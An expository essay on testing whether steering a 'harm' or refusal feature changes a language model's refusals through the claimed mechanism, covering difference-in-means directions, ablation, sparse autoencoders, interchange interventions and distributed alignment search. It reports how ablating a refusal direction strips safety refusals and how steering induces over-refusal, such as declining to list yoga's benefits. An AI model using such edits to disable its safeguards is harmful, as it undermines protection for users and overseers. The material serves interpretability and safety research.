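# Testing Whether Steering a Safety Feature Changes Refusal Through the Claimed Mechanism

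## What refusal steering does and what it is said to show

Refusal steering changes how often a language model declines requests by editing some of the numbers passed between its layers while it runs. The request and the model's weights stay the same. Researchers use the technique to study how safety training works, and they often treat a successful edit as evidence about mechanism. For example, if the model refuses more when they increase a certain internal feature, they conclude that this feature is how the model refuses. The edits are easy to reproduce, but the conclusion is a causal claim about the unedited model and needs more evidence than the edits supply.

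Developers fine-tune chat models to follow ordinary instructions and refuse harmful ones, usually with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A model over-refuses when it declines a harmless request. Declining to name a film's director because the model lacks the information is knowledge abstention, a different behaviour from refusal, and findings about one may not apply to the other.

### The residual stream and the two edits

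A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token alone. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. Steering can work because a vector added at an intermediate layer becomes part of the sum that later layers read.

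No single coordinate of the stream has to mean anything. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, together with the matrices that read and write it, and the model would behave exactly as before. So researchers look for directions, meaning vectors in the stream that they take to represent a concept. The simplest recipe needs two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. Write m₁ for the average state on the harmful prompts and m₀ for the average on the harmless ones. The difference-in-means direction is then

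v = m₁ − m₀,  r = v / |v|

where r is the same arrow as v, shrunk to length one. Real streams have hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to see the arithmetic. Suppose two harmful prompts produce the states (5, 6) and (7, 2), and two harmless prompts produce (1, 2) and (3, 0). The averages are (6, 4) and (2, 1), so v = (4, 3), which has length 5, and r = (0.8, 0.6). The dot product h·r gives a state's reading along the direction. The harmful prompts read 7.6 and 6.8, the harmless ones 2.0 and 2.4.

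Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the state h:

h′ = h + αr

Steering the harmless state (1, 2) with α = 5 gives (1, 2) + (4, 3) = (5, 5). The reading is then 7.0, about the same as for the harmful prompts. With α = 20, the result is (17, 14) and the reading is 22, roughly three times the highest reading from the four prompts. Both edits are called steering, but the second puts the reading far outside the feature's natural range, which is the range of values it takes on ordinary, unedited inputs.

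Directional ablation removes the component along r and leaves the rest:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

For the harmful state (7, 2) this gives (7, 2) − 6.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.56, −2.08), whose reading is zero. The two harmless prompts read 2.2 on average, so zero is not the harmless value here, and the ablation has pushed the reading below both of theirs. One has to measure whether zero is a normal reading in a real model.

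### Sparse autoencoders

A difference in means requires somebody to pick the contrast in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gets its directions another way: it is a separate small network that learns to rewrite the model's internal states as sums of a few features, with no labels. In the plain form given in *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), it encodes a state h into a list of numbers z and then rebuilds the state from that list:

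z = σ(hE + e),  ĥ = zD + b

E and D are learned matrices, e and b are learned offsets, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The list z is much longer than h. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most entries of z at zero. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) writes this penalty as a constant times the number of non-zero entries.

Each entry of z is a latent. It has an activation value, which measures how strongly it is present on this input, and a decoder direction, which is the row of D it contributes to the rebuilt state. To steer with a latent, one can add a multiple of its decoder direction to the stream, as with r, or clamp it, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value. If the decoder direction were (0.8, 0.6), clamping the latent from 2 up to 7 would shift the rebuilt state by (4, 3), the same change as before.

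People or other models give a latent a name like "harm" or "refusal" after inspecting the text on which it is active. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such a description can predict when a latent is active without confirming anything about its causal role.

### The 2024 experiment

Earlier researchers had found directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts and had used them to influence refusal, with mixed success. Later work keeps returning to the experiment by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They drew harmful instructions from four public collections and harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, using 128 of each to compute candidate directions and 32 of each to choose among them. They computed the difference in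 mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions at every layer, for every template token between the user's instruction and the reply. This produced many candidates for each model, from which they had to choose one.

To save compute when comparing candidates, they scored only the first token of the reply. The score is the log-odds that the model opens with one of its usual refusal tokens, so zero means even odds. They picked the candidate whose ablation gave the lowest score on harmful prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the candidate had to raise the average score on harmless prompts above zero, ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, and it had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction close to the output might just encode the word "I". The chosen direction came from layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3 8B and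 from layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. Adding it brought the harmless score to 7.7 in Llama-3 8B but only to 0.13, barely above even odds, in Llama-3 70B.

This procedure selects a direction based on the effects of editing it. The researchers then tested the selected direction on new prompts, which guards against a chance result, but the selection rule does not test whether ordinary refusals depend on that direction.

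Arditi and colleagues ran the procedure on 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. To induce refusal, they added v at its natural length, at one layer, across all token positions. To suppress refusal, they ablated r at every layer and every position, both before and after each attention step. In a 32-layer model, suppression therefore takes 64 edits per token, while inducing refusal takes one. Ablating at every layer makes sense because a later layer could otherwise write the direction back, but the result then does not show where in the model the direction matters.

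The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and ablation reduced refusal. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 0.95 to 0.01, and the share that a separate safety classifier judged safe fell from 0.97 to 0.15. Adding v on 100 harmless instructions produced over-refusal, and the refusals included reasons. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. The ablated Llama-3 8B still repeated a stock refusal sentence when asked to, so ablation had not simply blocked the refusal phrases.

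In a comparison in the paper's appendix, subtracting v from Llama-3 8B lowered the refusal score to 0.01, as ablation did. But subtraction raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 0.195 to 0.441 on its own ordinary replies to harmless instructions, while ablation raised it only to 0.213. The two edits had the same effect on refusal but disturbed the rest of the model by very different amounts, and this difference can't be seen from the refusal score alone.

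By "mediated" the authors meant something fairly specific. They called the direction necessary for refusal because erasing it stopped refusals, and sufficient because adding it caused them. Both words describe the results of edits. They also left a lot open. They presented the work as an existence proof, described their way of extracting the direction as probably not optimal, and warned that the result might not extend to larger or proprietary models. They did not claim to know what the direction stands for: it could be "harm", or "danger", or nothing with a simple name. Nor did they trace the route by which later layers turn it into a refusal. (Whether there is only one such direction is also in doubt, since Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, and *On the Steering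 Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports comparable control from several.)

### From control to use

Readers have often drawn stronger conclusions from such results than the original authors did. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) describe the inference that, because a feature tracks a concept and editing the feature changes the related behaviour, the model uses the feature to produce that behaviour. The premises are observations, but the conclusion is a claim about what happens inside the model when nobody is editing it.

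A feature that tracks harmful prompts is not enough by itself to produce refusal. Arditi and colleagues looked at four base models, the versions that exist before chat and safety training, and found that harmful prompts activated the refusal direction much as they did in the chat versions. Yet base models do not refuse harmful requests.

If a feature predicts refusal, showing that editing it also changes refusal adds less support for the claimed mechanism than one might think. Suppose everyone in an office goes home at half past five, and the heating switches off at about the same time. The temperature drops by a degree as people leave, so a thermometer on the wall would predict departures quite well. If someone chilled the office to five degrees at noon, everyone would go home then too. The temperature tracks leaving, and changing it can cause leaving, yet on a normal day people leave because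 of the clock. Two gentler experiments would show this. If the temperature were lowered by only one degree at noon, nobody would leave, and if the heating stayed on through the evening, everyone would still leave at half past five.

Joshi and colleagues make the same point using refusal as an example. If a layer's activations predict refusal, we can conclude that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If replacing those activations changes refusal, we can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that we have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold on new kinds of prompt. Many different internal arrangements would have produced the same steering result, so we can't tell from that result which one the model has.

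Che and Li split the claim that a feature "controls refusal" into four claims. Association means that the feature separates the two kinds of input, and control means that editing it changes the behaviour. Sufficiency means that the feature's natural values reproduce the behaviour, and use means that the model's behaviour depends on those values. A standard steering experiment provides evidence about association and control.

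### Three explanations of a successful edit

Suppose a researcher scales a feature labelled "harm" and refusals go up. There are three broad explanations, and they predict different things.

Steering may cause refusals only because of its magnitude. A large enough change to the residual stream could put it in a state that the later layers handle badly, and the model happens to respond by refusing. If so, random directions of the same length should produce about as many refusals as the safety feature's direction. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes a test of this sort on Gemma-2-9B-IT. Clamping 250 harm-related features to their average value on harmful prompts made the model refuse 8 of 50 benign questions, while random features matched for magnitude produced no refusals in 150 attempts. That is decent evidence against a pure magnitude effect in that experiment, though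 the effect of clamping was modest.

An off-target effect occurs when the edit changes something besides the named feature, and that other change causes the extra refusals. It is harder to catch because it depends on the direction, so a random control will not expose it. An SAE has far more latents than the stream has dimensions, so their decoder directions cannot all be perpendicular, and moving along one also changes the readings along others. In the two-dimensional example, adding (4, 3) to move along r also raises the reading along a neighbouring direction (0, 1) by 3. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) states that steering a feature "is rarely clean", and finds that the properties that best predict the side effects differ from one model to the next. Even an edit that moves only the named feature can have off-target effects, since Che and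 Li warn that a large enough push may recruit downstream pathways the model does not ordinarily use. If an off-target effect explains the extra refusals, other behaviours should shift along with refusal, and the extra refusals should disappear once the researcher holds the other affected parts at their unedited values.

The third possibility, mechanism transfer, is the one most people have in mind when they publish a steering result. Here the edit changes the variable that normally determines whether the model refuses, and the effect reaches the output through the model's usual pathway. This explanation makes the most demanding predictions of the three. Setting the feature to a value it takes on real harmful prompts should be enough to produce refusal, without a larger value. Giving a harmful prompt the feature value of a harmless one should reduce refusal, unless another component carries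 the same information. The edit should also act through the same later components that carry ordinary refusals.

A single edit can combine all three, and many probably do. If an edit makes the model refuse 40 more prompts out of 100, some of those refusals may come from the real mechanism and others from general disruption, so the useful question is how much each contributes.

The explanation for why steering works may not matter much to someone who only wants a model to refuse more often and who tests the edited model thoroughly. It matters a good deal to anyone who uses the feature to monitor or control the model and expects it to keep working on untested inputs. A monitor that tracks a "harm" latent relies on that latent staying tied to what the model does. If the model refuses through some other mechanism, that mechanism can fail while the latent still looks normal. Steering can also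 fail to correct a problem that is readable from the model's activations. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found this with failures on medical questions. The same steering code did work on refusal. The model refused 4 of 50 prompts before steering, and steering flipped 5 more from compliance to refusal.

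## Stating the claim as a causal model and testing it by interchange

The claim "the model refuses because it registers the request as harmful" is too loose to test because it doesn't name any part of the network or predict what a particular edit will do. Causal abstraction is a theory that provides a way to do both. It compares the network with a much smaller causal model that a person can read, and it defines what would make the small model a faithful simplification of the network. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned the theory into a three-stage experiment. The researcher writes down a causal model that might explain the behaviour, looks for places in the network that might hold its variables, and tests each place with interchange interventions, which copy an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another.

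### Causal abstraction

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. Intervening on a variable means setting it to a chosen value and letting the rules compute everything that depends on it. A neural network is also a causal model, with one variable for every number it computes, so one can intervene on both the network and a causal model of the claim and compare the results.

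Geiger and colleagues use arithmetic to explain the comparison. Suppose a network adds three digits, and the hypothesis is that it first computes the sum of the first two at some location and then adds the third. On the input (1, 2, 3), both the network and the causal model give 6. On (4, 5, 6), the causal model's intermediate sum is 9. If that 9 replaces the intermediate sum in the calculation for (1, 2, 3), the causal model gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, copying the network's state at that location from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) should make the network output 12 as well. This prediction is demanding because 12 is not the correct answer for either input.

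The general definition needs a map between the two models. In the version by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, the map assigns each variable of the causal model its own group of network variables, and a leftover group holds everything that the causal model ignores. Each assigned group also gets a function that translates its numerical state into a value of the high-level variable, for example from a pattern of activations to "harmful". These functions together translate whole states (call this translation τ) and interventions (call it ω). Write N for the network and C for the causal model, with a subscript for the intervention. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if

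τ(Nᵢ) = C_ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω can translate. On the left, one intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention first and then runs the causal model. Both routes have to end at the same values.

The same paper uses ordinary inputs to define the translation from activations to values such as "harmful". The network and the causal model receive the same input, and the network's state at the chosen location gets the value that the causal model computes. If two inputs produce the same state but call for different values, the abstraction fails for that map. States that no input produces get no translation, so the theory makes no prediction about an edit that puts the location into such a state.

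This is a good reason to use interchange interventions. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, that an interchange only sets a component to values it would actually take, unlike edits that add noise or insert a constant. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) likewise suggests that allowing only interventions with values that arise from the model may be more natural for neural networks.

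### The refusal claim as a causal model

A minimal causal model for refusal is a chain:

X → H → R → Y

X is the request. H is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. R is 1 if the model is going to refuse, and in the simplest version it copies H. Y is the reply, a refusal when R is 1 and an attempt to help when R is 0. An arrow also goes directly from X to Y, because the content of the reply depends on what the request is about.

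The researcher then has to propose a location for each variable, such as a direction in the residual stream at layer 12 for H and another direction at a later layer for R. Steering studies often propose only one location and call it "harm" or "refusal" without specifying where it belongs in the causal chain.

The causal model can be wrong even without an intervention. If R copies H, the network should refuse all harmful requests and no others, and every over-refusal is a counterexample. A researcher could respond by defining H as the network's own classification, mistakes included, or by giving R a second cause. These are different claims, and the researcher should choose one before the experiment. Geiger and colleagues avoided the problem in their case study by using only examples that the network labelled correctly. Doing the same for refusal would exclude over-refused prompts, so the result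 would not explain why the network over-refuses.

### One interchange, step by step

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, use pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as "Instructions to plant a flower" and "Instructions to plant a bomb". Let the flower prompt be the base, which is the input whose reply we watch, and the bomb prompt the source, which supplies the replacement value. Testing a location for H then goes like this:

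1. Run the model on the source and record the value at the location.
2. Run the model on the base, and when the computation reaches the location, overwrite its value with the recorded one.
3. Let the later layers carry on from there and write a reply.
4. Do the same in the causal model. H takes its value from the source, so H = 1, R = 1, and the predicted reply is a refusal.
5. Check whether the network's reply agrees.

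If the claim is right, the model will refuse to explain how to plant a flower. If it instead refused to talk about bombs, the location would carry the source prompt's topic as well as its harmfulness, and the label "H" would be too narrow.

Swapping R alone also predicts a refusal. H affects the reply only through R, so the reply can't reveal which of the two variables a location holds. To separate them, one needs something that depends on H and not on R. Suppose that, in a separate run under the same edit, the researcher asks the model whether the request is harmful, and suppose that the answer depends only on H. The predictions now differ:

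| Base | Source | Swapped | Reply to the request | "Is this request harmful?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | Bomb | H | changes to refusal | changes to yes |
| Flower | Bomb | R only | changes to refusal | stays no |
| Bomb | Flower | H | changes to compliance | changes to no |
| Bomb | Flower | R only | changes to compliance | stays yes |
| Flower | Another harmless request | H or R | stays compliance | stays no |

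Several groups have run experiments along these lines, with mixed answers about which of the two their directions represent.

An interchange can also use two sources. For example, the flower prompt can take its H value from the bomb prompt and, at the later location, its R value from another harmless prompt. The chain predicts compliance, because R overrides H. If the model refuses, harm information is reaching the reply by a route that bypasses the proposed location of R.

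### Interchange accuracy and its baselines

A real network will rarely match a causal model on every swap, so researchers report how often it does. Interchange accuracy is

(number of base–source pairs on which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction) / (number of pairs tested)

For refusal, this requires a rule that sorts replies into refusals and attempts to help. If the base and the source are the same prompt, the swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction*. Interchange accuracy is also weaker than the equation above, because it depends only on the output, while the equation requires every variable to match. A location for R can therefore get a perfect score as a location for H.

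The score depends heavily on which pairs go into it. The invented example below uses 100 pairs, 25 of each combination, and a model that normally refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless one. The last three columns give the number of matches for three swaps: one that has no effect on the model, one that makes the model refuse every prompt, and one at a feature that partly works.

| Base | Source | Predicted reply | No effect | Always refuses | Partly works |
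|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmful | refusal | 0 | 25 | 15 |
| Harmful | Harmless | compliance | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Harmless | Harmless | compliance | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Harmful | Harmful | refusal | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| All 100 pairs | | | 50 | 50 | 70 |

The feature scores 70%, which sounds respectable. But 50 of its 70 matches come from pairs whose base and source share a label. The causal model predicts no change there, so a location that has nothing to do with refusal passes all of them. On the 50 pairs with different labels, the feature matches 20 times, or 40%. If the researcher had happened to draw 80 same-label pairs and 20 others, the same feature would have scored 80 + 8 = 88%. In general, when every same-label pair matches, the score is

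s + (1 − s)a

where s is the share of same-label pairs and a is the accuracy on the rest. A feature with a = 0 still scores s.

There is no single chance level. Guessing at random gives about 50% on any mixture of pairs, and doing nothing gives s, so the overall score has to beat whichever is higher. On different-label pairs alone, doing nothing gives 0%, while random guessing and constant refusal both give about 50%. The feature scores only 40% on these pairs, but it apparently carries part of the harm information, because a swap that scrambled the model or made it refuse everything would have failed on many of the same-label pairs, and this one failed on none. It is better at producing refusals (15 of 25) than at removing them (5 of 25). An average over all 100 pairs hides this, so it is better to report the four rows separately.

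Geiger and colleagues addressed the problem by identifying "impactful pairs", for which the causal model predicts a changed output. Their case study used a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another and got 88% of a difficult test set right. They sampled 1,000 examples, swapped states between all million ordered pairs, and calculated the success rate at each location from the impactful pairs. They compared the results with those from probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from internal states. Probes detected the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location tried, but swapping it had the predicted effect at only a few. The network therefore did not use the relation in the predicted way at most of the locations where a probe could read it.

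### Choosing pairs that separate rival explanations

In the addition example, the right answer was 12, and few wrong hypotheses would predict that number. A refusal test has only two outcomes, so different causal models will often predict the same one. The test therefore needs input pairs for which the models predict different outcomes.

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) did this for pronouns in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*. One of their texts introduces a technician with "they", mentions a customer with "she", and then leaves a blank for the technician's pronoun. A model that binds the pronoun to the person should write "they", one that repeats the latest pronoun should write "she", and one that follows a stereotype about technicians should write "he". They built three sets of 14,400 pairs, each designed to isolate one of these mechanisms, because they warn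 that two mechanisms can get similar scores on mixed data just by predicting the same pronoun.

All three mechanisms could be recovered, with interchange accuracy at the best layer for each ranging from 0.60 to 1.00 across six models. No single mechanism accounted for the behaviour, but a weighted mixture of the three accounted for 91% to 99.5% of it. A high score for one causal model therefore doesn't rule out another that is active in the same network.

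A similar design would work for refusal. Suppose a model over-refuses a question about how to kill a stalled computer program. One hypothesis is that a location in the model represents whether the request is really harmful, and another is that it represents whether the request contains alarming words. The stalled-program question would be the source and the flower prompt the base. If the location represents harm, the model should still help with the flower. If it represents alarming words, and those words trigger refusal, the model should refuse. No number of pairs of plainly harmful and plainly harmless prompts can distinguish these hypotheses.

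### Distributed alignment search

Everything so far assumes that someone has proposed a location. Searching for one by hand is slow and can miss a variable that the network spreads over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the location instead.

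They motivate it with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs are both true. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the neurons sum to more than 1.8. On the input (0, 1) the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94, and on (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28. If the first neuron stored the first input, copying that neuron from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) would give "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The test fails because the network stores the first input along a direction that doesn't line up with either neuron. Rotating both states back by 20 degrees gives (0, 1) and (1, 1), and copying the first coordinate from the second into the first then gives (1, 1), which the network correctly treats as "true".

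For a residual stream of d dimensions, distributed alignment search learns a rotation Q. The swap works as follows: rotate the base state b and the source state s, replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source, keep the other d − k, and rotate back. With k = 1 this simplifies to

h′ = b + (s·r − b·r)r

where r is the direction that Q turns into the first coordinate. The swap gives the base the source's reading along r and leaves everything perpendicular to r alone. Take the two-dimensional example from earlier, with r = (0.8, 0.6), the harmless state (1, 2) as base and the harmful state (5, 6) as source. Their readings are 2.0 and 7.6, so the edited state is (1, 2) + 5.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (5.48, 5.36). Its reading along r is now 7.6, and its reading along the perpendicular direction (−0.6, 0.8) is still 1.0.

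In that example r came from a difference in means. Distributed alignment search picks Q by the effects of the swaps. For each training pair, the causal model supplies the correct output after the swap, and the loss is

Σ over pairs (b, s) of CE(network's output after the swap, causal model's output after the swap)

where CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving low probability to the right answer. Gradient descent adjusts Q to reduce this loss while the network and the causal model both stay frozen. (The earlier *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) used such swaps to train the network itself, so that it would come to have the structure of the causal model.) The researcher still chooses the layer, the token position and k, although a later variant, which Trinley and colleagues used, learns k as well.

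On a task about whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, the method reached an accuracy of 1.00 at the first layer of a small network, compared with 0.60 for a brute-force search over groups of neurons. It also reached 1.00 on a BERT model for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But when Geiger and colleagues searched inside the subspace they had found, they could split it almost perfectly into a part for each word's identity, so it stored the two words rather than the relation between them. A subspace for "harmful request" could likewise hold the request's topic, from which later layers compute whether the request is harmful.

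The accuracies in that paper's tables come from the training data, which is a weakness when the location is learned. A single direction in a 4,096-dimensional stream has thousands of adjustable numbers, while 100 refusal pairs provide only 100 yes-or-no outcomes, so a search could fit those pairs without finding anything general. The same authors found that, with a large enough hidden layer, the search could raise the score even on a random, untrained network. A fair test therefore scores the finished rotation on new pairs, preferably with new topics and wording, and uses a separate set of pairs to choose the layer and k. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark has a similar safeguard, with separate data for training, tuning and testing, plus a private test set. For one task, the private set contains names that appear nowhere in the public training or test data.

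On that benchmark, distributed alignment search was the best method for locating causal variables, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. This should make us more cautious about harm latents, since researchers who steer with a latent rely on the autoencoder having isolated the right variable. But the evidence is indirect, because the benchmark's four tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and refusal may behave differently.

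### Why steering is a different experiment

Steering adds the same vector to every input and has no source prompt. In the two-dimensional example, adding 5r gave a harmless prompt a reading typical of harmful prompts, but the same edit raises a harmful prompt's reading from 7.6 to 12.6, well above that of any of the four unedited prompts. An interchange between the two harmful prompts would have moved that reading from 7.6 to 6.8, and we would predict that the model still refuses.

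For the steered runs, the causal model predicts only that refusals become more frequent, and an edit that made the language model refuse everything would satisfy that prediction. An interchange tests a specific prediction for each pair, which is what the reply would be if one request had the other's harm value. Sometimes the reply should not change. On the 100 pairs in the table, an edit that always causes refusal scores 50%. If the steered value lies outside the natural range, the translation from activations to values of H isn't defined there, so the edit doesn't correspond to any intervention on H.

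Some steering experiments come closer to an interchange than others. Arditi and colleagues added the difference between the mean harmful and mean harmless activations without rescaling it, which moves an average harmless prompt to the average harmful reading along that direction. For such a prompt, the edit is close to an interchange along that direction with the average harmful prompt as the source. The match is worse for prompts far from the average. Directional ablation sets H to "harmless" only if zero is a normal reading for harmless prompts.

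### Steering edits built from interchange

Some methods use interchange to design a steering edit. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues use it to choose where to steer. They work with attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and treat "harmful" as the variable that carries the effect of the prompt to the reply. For each of 50 pairs they run the harmless prompt, replace one head's output with its output on the harmful prompt, and compute

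log P(reply to the harmful prompt) − log P(reply to the harmless prompt)

The unedited model wrote both replies earlier, and P is the probability that the edited model gives to the whole text of a reply. The highest-scoring heads are those whose swap most favours the refusal. These scores rank the heads, but they don't measure interchange accuracy, which is how often a swap at the selected heads produces the predicted reply. Even the top-ranked head could have a small effect.

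Next they steer the top-ranked heads, usually by adding a multiple of the difference between the head's mean output on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. A second language model judges the results. An edit succeeds only if the judge strongly agrees that the reply shows more hesitation than the original one and also gives it full marks for fluency and relevance, so these figures measure hesitation and don't count outright refusals. The table gives the success rates averaged over 120 combinations of steering strength and share of heads, for difference-in-means steering:

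| Model | Heads chosen by interchange | Heads chosen by probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| OLMo 13B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Interchange beats random choice in all three models and beats probes in two of them. Estimating the effect of every swap from gradients takes less compute and does about as well, at 0.41, 0.55 and 0.23. On harmless prompts from Alpaca, which were not used to choose the heads, the best settings succeeded 40% to 80% of the time, depending on the model.

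The same study also tests representation fine-tuning (ReFT), an earlier method whose formula comes from the swap in distributed alignment search. Write z for a head's output and Q for a matrix that reads off k learned coordinates. The interchange and the ReFT edit are then

z′ = z + Qᵀ(Qz_source − Qz)

z′ = z + Qᵀ(Wz + c − Qz)

ReFT replaces the source's value in the interchange with a learned function of the base, Wz + c. It is trained to make harmless prompts produce the refusal text, and nothing in the formula keeps Wz + c within the range that harmful prompts produce. So its success doesn't count as passing an interchange test, even though the method is derived from one. It was also less effective here than adding a difference in means, with averages of 0.40, 0.24 and 0.10 on the heads that interchange had selected.

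In Qwen, adding the mean difference at its natural size to the top 5% of heads by interchange succeeded on 2% of prompts. Adding six times that amount succeeded on 90%, compared with 12% for a random 5% of heads at the same strength. Interchange had clearly found heads with unusual influence over hesitation, but the edit that worked was much larger than the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The advantage disappeared when the researchers steered 10% of heads at six times the natural size, with success on 88% of prompts for the selected heads and 90% for random ones. A natural-sized edit did work when they applied it to every head in the model, succeeding on 94% of prompts. This is the closest of these experiments to an interchange, but it changes every head's output at once, so it can't show which heads carry H.

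## How an interchange test can mislead

An interchange test can succeed even when the causal model is wrong. The swap may change the reply as predicted even though the network doesn't use the tested location to produce the behaviour on ordinary inputs. The risk is greatest when a search such as distributed alignment search has picked the location, because it keeps any direction whose swap gives the right outputs, regardless of how the swap produces them.

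### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens in a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first hidden value equals the input, but it is disconnected because its output weight is zero, so changing it does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every input but would affect the output if changed. The third also equals the input and carries it to the output.

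With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Swapping along r = (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that leaves out h₃, gives the same output. The two states differ by 4/√2 along r, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base and produces (3, 2, 1), for an output of 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. This direction would get perfect interchange accuracy on any set of inputs. The swap takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected value, h₁, and uses it to change the dormant value, h₂, which plays no part in an ordinary run.

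In the base models that Arditi and colleagues examined, one direction separated harmful from harmless prompts without driving refusal. If steering along another direction triggers refusal, a search could combine the two and return something that looks like a harm variable.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small. Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP, a small network that expands the stream at each token into a longer list of hidden values and then compresses the result. Here it goes from 768 numbers to 3,072 and back to 768, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions are disconnected. In the test sentences Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to somebody, and the model should supply "Mary". The researchers searched for a direction that records which name came first, once in the MLP's hidden layer and once in the residual stream after the same layer.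 They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and repeated the swap. (For the stream, they counted as connected only what three attention heads known to matter for this task read.)

| What they swapped | Preference for the right name removed | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
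| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The middle column measures the preference in log-odds, and a value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The MLP direction removed nearly half of the preference, but swapping the entire hidden state slightly strengthened it. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of its effect. Testing on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates didn't expose the problem. The researchers found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such a direction needn't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

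### The reply, and what is still in dispute

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by several of the developers of distributed alignment search, reports similar accuracies, about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything, so they see no success to call illusory. They also distrust the log-odds score because the model's preference can halve without changing any answer, as when its probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended the score because several components often share a job, and three with this much influence would together flip the answer. Both points are reasonable, so a refusal study should report both the shift in log-odds and the share of replies that change.

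Their other objection is that the test for disconnected parts also rejects good directions. In the toy network, the part of the h₃ direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along it from 5 into 1 gives 1.8, so the direction that carries the signal keeps only 20% of its effect. But the swap formula assumes a direction of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. After rescaling, the swap gives 5 and h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, which appears to be a mistake. Even with rescaling, the test can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network, because the illusory direction also passes. The toy output depends on a single direction in the hidden layer, and the connected parts of both candidates lie along it. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

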